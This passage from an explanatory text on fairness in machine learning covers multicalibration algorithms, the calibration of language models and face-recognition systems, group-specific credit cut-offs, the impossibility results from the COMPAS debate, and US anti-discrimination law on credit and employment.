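| After adding 0.10 for older people scored 0.4–0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| After subtracting 0.10 for women scored 0.4–0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Raising all the women's scores helps the older women but spoils the younger women's scores, which had been correct. The last shift restores them. Older women end up with the correct score even though nobody listed them as a group.

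This can improve decisions as well as probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, the original scores flag nobody and miss 125 ill people. The new scores flag the older women, which finds 55 ill people and raises 45 false alarms, so total errors fall from 125 to 115. A single temperature could not do this, because people with equal scores would still have equal scores after scaling.

The algorithm cannot remove the other 115 errors. Each shift adds the same amount to everyone in a group and score range, so two older women who both start at 0.35 receive the same shifts and finish at 0.55, even if one is ill and the other healthy. Any two cases with the same starting score and the same group memberships will also finish with the same score.

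The process always ends, because every shift reduces the squared error on the calibration data. If a set $S$ of the $n$ cases has scores that are too low by $\Delta$ on average, adding $\Delta$ to them lowers the average squared error by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\left[(y_i-f_i)^2-(y_i-f_i-\Delta)^2\right]=\frac{|S|}{n}\,\Delta^2$$

The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. If the smallest group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the data, every shift lowers the error by at least $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$, so the algorithm makes at most $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$ shifts. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1 and a smallest group of 0.5% of the data, this limit is two million shifts, although the example needed only three.

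### How much data this takes

Removing the gaps in the calibration data doesn't guarantee good scores on new cases. In a group of 1,000 people with $\alpha=0.05$, the algorithm will act on a score range that contains only six of them, and six people's labels can easily be unrepresentative by chance. Hansen and colleagues estimate that a guarantee typically needs on the order of $1/(\alpha^4\lambda^{1.5})$ cases, so halving the tolerated gap $\alpha$ takes 16 times as much data. The known bounds also grow with $1/\gamma$, so guarantees for small groups require more data.

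Adding more groups increases the error much less. Futami and Ishida study datasets with incomplete labels, such as those where only some positive cases are labeled. For a finite list of groups and score ranges, the error in measuring multicalibration there grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(2|C||W|)/n}$, where $|C|$ is the number of groups and $|W|$ the number of ranges. With ten ranges, going from one group to 20 raises this bound by only about 41%. But their measure gives small groups little weight, so each group still needs enough members.

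### Small gains on tables

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. Five of the datasets are tables, with labels for high income, response to a bank's marketing calls, credit card default, mortgage approval and frequent medical visits. They trained six types of model on these tables, including small neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions.

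They compared the unadjusted models with the 2018 algorithm and with a later family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), which treat multicalibration as a game between two players. They also tried methods that ignore groups, such as Platt scaling. Their main measure was the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on fixed bins. They chose each method's settings by this measure too, on separate validation data. These are the results for the neural networks:

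| Table | Worst-group error: unadjusted | 2018 algorithm | Game-based | Accuracy: unadjusted | 2018 algorithm | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 81.2% | 61.5% | 81.0% |
| Bank marketing | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 90.1% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit default | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.073 | 81.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Mortgages | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 82.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% |
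| Medical visits | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 86.4% | 83.5% | 86.4% |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration did not significantly improve small neural networks on tabular data. The mortgage data are a partial exception, since the game-based algorithms lowered the worst-group error by almost 0.03 without reducing accuracy.

Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance. The smallest group in the credit data, married people over 60, has 225 members, of whom about 45 are in the test set. Dividing those 45 into ten score ranges leaves four or five people in each, so even perfectly calibrated scores would appear miscalibrated.

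The 2018 algorithm's accuracy is probably low because the reported results come from runs in which no model was trained. On the medical data (a survey called MEPS), its results are identical for all six types of model, with a worst-group error of 0.104 and an accuracy of 83.5%. Hansen and colleagues varied the share of the training data set aside for calibration, up to 100%. At 100%, no data remain for training a model, so they gave every case a starting score of 0.5. The final scores can then depend only on group memberships, not on the type of model.

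The accuracy fits this explanation. About 83% of the households made fewer than ten medical visits, so answering "no" every time would be about as accurate. On the other four tables, the 2018 algorithm's accuracy for neural networks is also close to that of always giving the more common answer. Choosing settings by worst-group calibration alone therefore seems to have selected scores that don't depend on the trained model. Like the scores from the bank that looks only at neighbourhoods, they can be fairly well calibrated for the listed groups while containing little information about individuals.

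This weakens some of the evidence that multicalibration helps badly calibrated models. On the medical data, the 2018 algorithm cut the worst-group error of support vector machines from 0.186 to 0.104 and that of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, from 0.287 to 0.104. But it probably did this by replacing their scores entirely. The support vector machines also started at a disadvantage, because the researchers used their yes-or-no predictions as scores of 1 and 0.

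The mortgage data provide better evidence. The algorithm reduced the worst-group error on these data from 0.165 to 0.059 for naive Bayes and from 0.101 to 0.040 for logistic regression, and it slightly raised the accuracy of both.

Isotonic regression sometimes reduced the worst-group error nearly as much as multicalibration, without using groups. It replaces each score with the observed frequency of positives among cases with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower frequency. For naive Bayes, it brought the worst-group error down to 0.122 on the medical data, close to the 2018 algorithm's 0.104, but only to 0.116 on the mortgage data. It has no settings to tune, whereas trying all the settings of the multicalibration algorithms took one to two hours for a single model with 100,000 calibration cases.

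### Why ordinary training often calibrates groups

Most of the neural networks had fairly small group errors before any adjustment, and their training loss helps explain this. The usual loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability. If 70% of similar cases are positive, a score of $p$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.7$. Scores that are too low for one group therefore cause avoidable loss, which training tends to remove if the model can raise that group's scores separately.

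For logistic regression the effect is exact. Suppose group membership is one of the inputs, and training reaches the minimum without any penalty on large coefficients. The derivative of the loss with respect to the membership coefficient is then zero, which gives

$$\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-p_i)=0$$

So the group's average score equals its share of positives in the training data, but its scores may still be too high in one range and too low in another.

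The formula for the squared error also applies to score ranges. If a model's squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, shifting its scores can lower that error by at most $\varepsilon$. If a group and score range together contain a share $s$ of all cases, the scores there are therefore off by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/s}$ on average. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, this limit is 0.1 for a share of 10%, but 0.45 for a share of 0.5%, which is too loose to guarantee much.

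Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt made a similar argument in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (2019), linking group calibration to good overall performance. Błasiok and colleagues later proved that minimizing a proper loss over a family of large neural networks can produce multicalibration for groups that smaller networks can identify. Hansen and colleagues caution that these proofs assume an idealized training procedure.

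The argument fails for small groups and for groups that the model cannot recognize from its inputs. It also fails if the training method doesn't minimize a proper loss on representative data. Reweighting and group DRO, for example, are designed to change what the model minimizes. Naive Bayes treats features as independent, so it counts correlated evidence more than once and its scores become too extreme. The argument can also fail because of overfitting, as with the overconfident image networks.

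Overfitting is also why the operator needs fresh data for the adjustment. When Hansen and colleagues ran the 2018 algorithm on the same data used to train the random forests, the forests' worst-group error on the income data rose from 0.050 to 0.120. A forest partly memorizes its training labels, so its scores on those cases probably look too cautious, and the algorithm then makes them more extreme.

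Setting data aside for calibration can also lower accuracy. For neural networks on the mortgage data, worst-group calibration was best with 40% of the training data reserved, while accuracy was best with 10%. Accuracy differed by about two percentage points between the two settings.

### Larger gains on images and text

The other four datasets contain between 200,000 and 456,000 examples each. Camelyon17 consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, some with tumours, and its groups are hospitals and individual slides. In CelebA the task is to recognize hair colour, with groups such as men or people wearing hats. The groups in Civil Comments are based on identity mentions, and those in a set of Amazon reviews on words such as "book". The table gives the worst-group calibration error, averaged over three ways of splitting the data:

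| Dataset and network | Unadjusted | 2018 algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, ViT | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| CelebA, ViT | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
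| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 | 0.069 |

The 2018 algorithm worked much better on images and text than on tables. It removed about three quarters of the worst-group error of the vision transformer (ViT) on Camelyon17, and accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.8%. On the Amazon reviews it halved the worst-group error, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. The change for the ResNet-50 was within the variation between splits.

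Larger calibration sets probably helped because they make each shift depend less on chance. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training had not captured these groups well enough, which would leave the algorithm more to correct.

For DistilBERT on Civil Comments, isotonic regression had the lowest worst-group error, although it ignores which identities a comment mentions. About half of the worst group's error must therefore have come from a distortion that a single curve for all comments could correct. Isotonic regression's lead over the multicalibration algorithms is uncertain because there were only three splits, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007. On CelebA, it nearly doubled the ResNet-50's worst-group error. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first and then measuring the error in every group.

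These methods also reproduce any prejudice in the labels. In Civil Comments, raters marked 36% of the comments that mention Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so calibrated scores for comments that mention Black people must average 0.36.

### Groups that nobody has listed

A language model may be overconfident about one kind of question and underconfident about another, even when no label separates the two. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) developed a method that automatically looks for such groups of questions.

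For each question $x_i$ they record the model's confidence $f_i$, whether its answer was right ($y_i$ is 1 or 0) and the model's hidden state, the numbers that its last layer computes at the end of the prompt. A small additional network $\phi$ turns the hidden state into a point with 128 coordinates. The estimated calibration error at a question $x$ is then a weighted average of the residuals $r_i=y_i-f_i$ of training questions, in which nearby questions count most:

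$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K_i(x)\,r_i}{\sum_i K_i(x)},\qquad K_i(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A negative value means that the model is overconfident in that region, and a positive value means that it is underconfident.

They train $\phi$ to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible. When overconfident and underconfident questions lie close together, their residuals cancel, so training moves them apart. The network could also raise the average by isolating every question from the others, but that would only fit noise. A penalty for having too few neighbours prevents this.

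In a test with artificial data, the true log-odds were 1 below the model's in one cluster, equal in another and 1 above in a third. Overall calibration looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled. The method's estimates of these errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied twelve language models from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical MedMCQA) and HH-RLHF, where the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, they compared the calibration error over all test questions with the error in the worse of two discovered regions, one where the model was overconfident and one where it was underconfident.

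The worse region's error was higher by at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations. In these 18, that region contained 41% of the test questions on average, so the method was finding more than a few odd cases. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the difference was 0.13. Many other combinations had almost no difference, including all three Qwen3 models on MedMCQA, where it was at most 0.002.

A method that searches for bad regions may find some by chance. To check this, the researchers shuffled the training and validation labels for six combinations and repeated the whole search 20 times. The real differences were larger than the shuffled ones in all six. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the search found an average difference of 0.063 even with shuffled labels, which is nearly half the real difference and above the cut-off of 0.06. The count of 18 may therefore be somewhat too high.

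The estimates can also correct the scores by lowering confidence in overconfident regions and raising it in underconfident ones. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration, but their results were less consistent in the discovered regions, and they often worsened calibration on questions that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without harming the rest. This comparison favours the local method somewhat, because its own estimates define the regions.

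The local method should still have an advantage if the operator has access to the hidden state, because it can then give different corrections to two questions with the same confidence. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression must correct both in the same way.

### After preference training

These twelve were base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers usually train base models further to give answers that people prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoided models with this further training because earlier work suggests it can damage calibration. They cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who studied the damage from preference training and proposed another round of fine-tuning to repair it. They also cite Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), who found that base models can be well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, but that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning,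 or step-by-step reasoning, can destroy this calibration.

The change of objective may explain this. Suppose that answer A is right in 70% of similar cases and B in the rest. Base models minimize a proper loss, which would hold the score for A at 0.7. If a model instead earns one point for each right answer, and chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it earns $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$ points on average. This is highest at $p=1$, so the reward pushes the score for A towards certainty. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the base model. A single temperature can correct the overconfidence only if confidence has risen by about the same factor on every subject.

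### Face recognition without group labels

Face recognition systems turn each photograph into a vector and compare two photographs by the cosine similarity $s$ of their vectors. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the system decides that both show the same person. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) addresses the problem that the same similarity can correspond to different probabilities of a match for different faces. For the FaceNet network, a single curve converting similarity to probability overestimated the chance of a match for pairs of Asian faces and underestimated it for pairs of white faces.

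The method uses the similarity and the midpoint of two photographs' vectors to predict whether the photographs match. The midpoint indicates what kind of faces they show. One version is a logistic regression on these inputs, and another is a neural network with 1,024 hidden units. A third starts with Platt scaling and adds a linear correction that also uses the distances to the 20 nearest training pairs. None of the versions needs data on anyone's ethnicity or gender, in training or in use.

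The justification resembles the one for ordinary training. Let $X$ stand for the inputs and $p(X)=E[Y\mid X]$ for the true probability of a match. If the inputs determine a pair's group $G$, then

$$E[Y\mid p(X),G]=p(X)$$

so the true probabilities are calibrated in every such group, even if nobody has listed it. Brown and Russell point out that a model fitted to limited data only approximates these probabilities, and that the midpoint may not contain enough information to determine the group.

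They report that the method often improved the ranking and the probabilities for the worst-served group. Its effect on overall recognition was mixed. They tested three recognition networks on three benchmarks, measuring the share of true matches that a system finds when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 non-matching pairs. The logistic regression version raised this share from 50.7% to 60.2% for the MagFace network on the LFW benchmark. But the logistic regression and nearest-neighbour versions each did worse than the unadjusted similarity in four of the nine combinations of network and benchmark, and the neural network version did worse in all nine.

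The neural network version probably overfitted on LFW, which provides only about 5,400 pairs for fitting its roughly 527,000 parameters. With MagFace, it found just 27.8% of the true matches on LFW.

Knowing the true groups did not always help. On RFW, a benchmark with four ethnic groups, calibrating each ethnicity separately found 63.8% of the true matches with the ArcFace R100 network. The nearest-neighbour version found 64.9%. FairCal, an older method that sorts faces into 100 clusters without group labels and calibrates each cluster separately, found 65.9%. Similarities overlap widely between ethnic groups, so two pairs from the same group can still need different corrections.

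## Group thresholds for credit scores: what can be equalized, and at what cost

A lender that uses one cut-off for everybody can refuse reliable borrowers far more often in one group than in another, even when its scores are calibrated. Hardt and colleagues used American credit scores to work out how far separate cut-offs can equalize these errors, and what that costs the lender.

### Rules that see only the score and the group

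Hardt and colleagues study derived predictors, which make decisions using only an applicant's score and group, and may include a random draw. These rules don't separately use income, payment history or the other features behind the score. To design one, an analyst needs only aggregate statistics on scores and outcomes in each group.

A positive case here is an applicant who would repay. Each possible cut-off has a true positive rate, the share of future repayers who would get a loan, and a false positive rate, the share of future defaulters who would get one. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The AUC used earlier is the area under this curve. The higher the curve, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group.

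Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point in this plot. Suppose the score works better for group A than for group B:

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, cut-off 700 | 50% | 0% |
| Group A, cut-off 600 | 90% | 20% |
| Group B, cut-off 600 | 60% | 20% |

If the lender keeps approving 60% of group B's repayers and 20% of its defaulters, no single cut-off gives group A the same rates. A cut-off between 600 and 700 that approves 60% of group A's repayers approves fewer than 20% of its defaulters. The lender can still match both rates with a lottery, by approving everyone in group A who scores above 700 and a random fifth of the rest. This approves 20% of the defaulters and 60% of the repayers, made up of the 50% who score above 700 and a fifth of the other 50%.

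The lottery between two cut-offs makes decisions in group A worse without improving those in group B. It can reach any combination of true and false positive rates on the straight line between two points of a group's ROC curve, so it adds combinations below the curve but hardly any above it. Groups can share only the combinations that each of them can reach. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate they can share is therefore limited by the group with the lowest curve, for which the score works worst at that rate.

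Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, under which only true positive rates must be equal. The lender could then approve 60% of group A's repayers and fewer than 20% of its defaulters with one fixed cut-off and no lottery, and would keep the benefit of the better score.

### What each rule costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people using 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003. The credit bureau TransUnion produced these scores on a scale from 300 to 850. People counted as defaulters if they were at least 90 days late paying a debt on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

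Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and at that score about 18% of people defaulted. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as refusing a repayer. They computed the most profitable cut-offs under five rules:

| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
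|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; each group's cut-off is where 82% of its members repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among repayers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among repayers and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates among all applicants | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but Black borrowers who would repay were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian borrowers who would repay. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it by definition, and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

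Equalized odds cost the lender over twice as much profit as equal opportunity because it held every group to the lowest ROC curve. The scores were most accurate for white applicants, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. It also lent more cautiously, so repayers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. The profit figures are only illustrative, since the study counted a default on any account, while the default rate on individual new loans was around 2%.

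Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) criticize the lottery in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. They applied it to the same kind of credit data, with scores from 0 to 100. A white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite having almost the same risk as the one at 25. Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance with one that rises smoothly with the score, and report that this preserves both equalized odds and accuracy. Two people in the same group with the same score can still get different decisions.

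### What training must leave in the score

Hardt and colleagues prove that adjustment works well if the score is close to the true probability of the label, given all the features and the group. Let $\hat R$ be the available score and $R^*$ the true probability. For people of one group with one outcome, compare the shares that the two scores place above a given cut-off. The distance $d_K(\hat R,R^*)$ is the largest difference between these shares over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes. The best equalized-odds rule $\hat Y$ derived from $\hat R$ then satisfies

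$$E[\ell(\hat Y,Y)]\le E[\ell(Y^*,Y)]+2\sqrt2\,d_K(\hat R,R^*)$$

Here $Y^*$ is the best equalized-odds classifier that can be built from the features and the group, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a mistake is, from 0 to 1. If the shares never differ by more than 0.02, the rule made by adjusting the available score has an average loss at most 0.057 higher than that of $Y^*$. The theorem compares the rule only with $Y^*$, which may itself perform poorly.

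A score can have a low error rate without being close to the true probability in this sense. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a classifier that is right 90% of the time but becomes useless after adjustment. In a version with 1,000 applicants, half repay. Group membership, coded as 1 or 0, matches the repayment label for 90% of applicants, and another feature matches it for 80%. This other feature is fair because its accuracy for repayers is the same in both groups, and so is its accuracy for defaulters.

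| Group | Feature | Repayers | Defaulters | True probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

Training on 0-1 loss minimizes the number of wrong yes-or-no answers. Most people in both rows of group 1 repay, and most people in both rows of group 0 default. The best classifier therefore answers "yes" for all of group 1 and "no" for all of group 0, with an error rate of 10%. The feature never changes an answer, so the output contains no information about it.

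Suppose an operator tries to achieve equalized odds with this output. The output is the same for everyone in a group, so the operator can only choose one approval probability per group, which applies to repayers and defaulters alike. Equalized odds then requires the same probability $r$ in both groups. The error rate is $0.5(1-r)+0.5r=0.5$ for every $r$, so the operator can do no better than approving everybody or nobody. Approving the applicants whose feature is 1 would also have satisfied equalized odds, with 20% errors. The theorem's distance $d_K$ is 1 here, its largest possible value, so the bound guarantees nothing.

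A model trained to output true probabilities avoids this problem. Under a proper loss, such as squared loss, the model has to tell the four rows apart even where the feature doesn't change the more likely answer. With cut-offs of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, the lender approves exactly the applicants whose feature is 1 and reaches the 20%. Belonging to group 1 raises an applicant's logit by 4.4 whatever the value of the feature, and separate cut-offs remove this offset.

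The failure returns if the model cannot represent the true probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues consider linear models that may use only one feature. Minimizing squared loss selects group membership as that feature because it predicts better, and the resulting model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the best fair adjustment is again a constant prediction, which is wrong 50% of the time.

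A cap on the coefficients, which developers use to prevent overfitting, can do the same. If the absolute values of the two coefficients can add up to at most 0.3, the best linear model is $0.35+0.3A$, where $A$ is the group, and the other feature gets no weight. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be addressed during training. They propose training with a constraint on the difference in error rates and then correcting whatever difference remains. Their examples prove that adjustment after training can fail badly, but not that it often does. Large tests on census data provide some evidence about how often it fails.

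### Why calibrated groups have unequal error rates

Scores that equal the true probabilities are a good basis for group thresholds, but on their own they usually violate equalized odds. This conflict became public over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

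Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, here the share of its members who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of high-risk ratings that turn out correct. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

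If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
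| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 306 | 234 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 204/490 = 42% | 156/610 = 26% |

The same conflict applies to the scores before anyone chooses a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the positives of both groups, and equal average scores for the negatives. They prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If the conditions hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

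A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, a share $s$ of the people with score $s$ are positive and a share $1-s$ are negative. The negatives' scores add up to $s(1-s)$ per person, and so do the amounts by which the positives' scores fall short of 1. Summing over all scores gives

$$(1-\mu)\,c_{fp}=\mu\,c_{fn}$$

where $\mu$ is the base rate, $c_{fp}$ the average score of the negatives and $c_{fn}$ the average shortfall of the positives. At a base rate of 51%, $c_{fn}$ is 0.96 times $c_{fp}$, and at 39% it is 1.56 times $c_{fp}$. Two groups with these base rates can match on both only if both are zero.

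Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model's scores within each group, so when groups have different base rates, their error rates will also tend to differ, even if nothing went wrong in training.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep the scores calibrated and equalize just one error measure across groups, such as the average score of the negatives. If the existing scores are already the best available for each group, this requires making the better-served group's scores less informative. Their method does so by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with that group's base rate.

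Suppose people who don't reoffend have an average score of 0.30 in the group with a base rate of 51%, and 0.25 in the group with a base rate of 39%. To raise 0.25 to 0.30, the operator must give a random 36% of the second group a score of 0.39, its base rate. This widens the gap between the two groups' reoffenders, because their scores now fall short of 1 by an average of 0.47 in the second group, up from 0.39, while the average shortfall in the first group stays at 0.29. Nobody in the first group gets a better score. Pleiss and colleagues call the result unsettling and suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better in practice.

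Abstention can partly avoid the impossibility theorem, which does not apply when groups have equal base rates. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that defers some cases to another decision-maker. At each score, it defers a random share of one or both groups so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in each group. Since the scores are calibrated, the remaining groups also have the same base rate, and a single threshold gives them equal error rates and equally reliable decisions. The system has to defer some people for whom its predictions are high-confidence, and how many depends on how much the original distributions differ. The guarantee covers only the cases the system decides, and the impossibility still holds for the whole process, including the deferred cases.

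### Approvals that mean the same in every group

A lender might give up on equal error rates and ask only that approved applicants be equally likely to repay in every group, and refused applicants likewise. A common cut-off usually fails to achieve this, even with calibrated scores. Suppose all approved applicants in one group score 0.9, while half of those in another group score 0.9 and half score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of approved applicants repay in the first group and 75% in the second.

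Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, found the most accurate rule that avoids this. Let $\mu$ now be the share of a group that the lender approves, $p$ the share of repayers among the approved, $q$ the share among the refused and $\pi$ the group's overall share of repayers. These are related by

$$\pi=\mu p+(1-\mu)q$$

For a given $\mu$, the lender gets the highest $p$ and the lowest $q$ by approving from the top score downwards, choosing at random among applicants at the last score if necessary. Mixing this rule with random approvals moves both $p$ and $q$ towards $\pi$. Together these rules cover every pair $(p,q)$ the group can have. The algorithm finds the pairs that all groups can share and selects the one with the fewest errors, or the lowest weighted total if some errors are worse than others.

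Benger and Ligett applied it to credit scores for Black and white applicants:

| | Unconstrained: white | Unconstrained: Black | Equalized: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers among the approved | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| Repayers among the refused | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.2% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points, but most of the change affects Black applicants. Solving the equation for $\mu$ shows that the share of them who get a loan drops by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, whatever their overall repayment rate, compared with at most about 4 points for white applicants. Equal opportunity would instead have lowered the cut-off for Black applicants, because those who would repay were denied loans more often than their counterparts in other groups.

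The equalized rule also requires a lottery for white applicants, even though their scores would allow more accurate decisions. With many groups, there may be no pair that all of them can share. On census data with income as the label and sex as the group, the loss was smaller, with accuracy falling from 81.9% to 81.7%.

### Are equal error rates the right aim?

As Chouldechova recounts, Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had used the wrong test and should have checked for calibration, which COMPAS passes. The example with 42% and 26% partly supports them. In that example, people rated high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. The gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the groups' different base rates.

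Hardt and colleagues describe a case that makes equalized odds look misguided. In it, repayment depends only on wealth, wealth differs between racial groups, and the lender scores people by wealth alone. The score violates equalized odds, and correcting it means treating equally wealthy people differently because of their race. In a second case, the lender lowers people's scores for belonging to a group, beyond what their finances indicate. Hardt and colleagues construct the two cases so that scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution. No test based only on these three can therefore distinguish a score that profiles people by race from one that uses only wealth. For this reason, they treat a violation as grounds to investigate, but don't take it as proof that a score is unfair, or its absence as proof that a score is fair.

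The main reply is that a common cut-off puts the burden of imperfect prediction on applicants who would repay but look like defaulters because the score lacks the information to tell them apart. It also gives the lender little reason to study a small group more closely. Equal opportunity moves much of the burden to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. Chouldechova adds that false positives do harm. If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, the Black defendants in the example who don't reoffend would serve on average about two months more than the white defendants who don't. Kleinberg and colleagues note that such people have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

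This reply is more convincing for equal opportunity than for equalized odds. In the credit study, equalized odds made loans harder to get for repayers in every group, so they shared the burden with the lender. The reply also assumes that the decision-maker can improve the prediction. A court that buys a finished tool may not be able to, and a better model helps little if the outcome is hard to predict from any available data. Both sides assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, but in some hospital risk scores they are not.

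### What the law allows

A lender in the United States may not set separate cut-offs by race or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A statistically sound scoring system may consider age, however, as long as this does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 or older. Lenders may also favour these applicants, so a lower cut-off for them is lawful.

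A 2026 change to the regulation removed much of what remained. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, provides that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral policies for their unequal effects. Lenders could previously set up special purpose credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, they may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The rule takes effect on July 21, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The firm considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. The Supreme Court has separately allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

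Section 703(l) of Title VII of the U.S. Civil Rights Act, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII also allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer whose single cut-off has an unjustified unequal effect can therefore be sued, but cannot respond by setting a separate cut-off for each race. It has to change the test or how much weight it gives the result.

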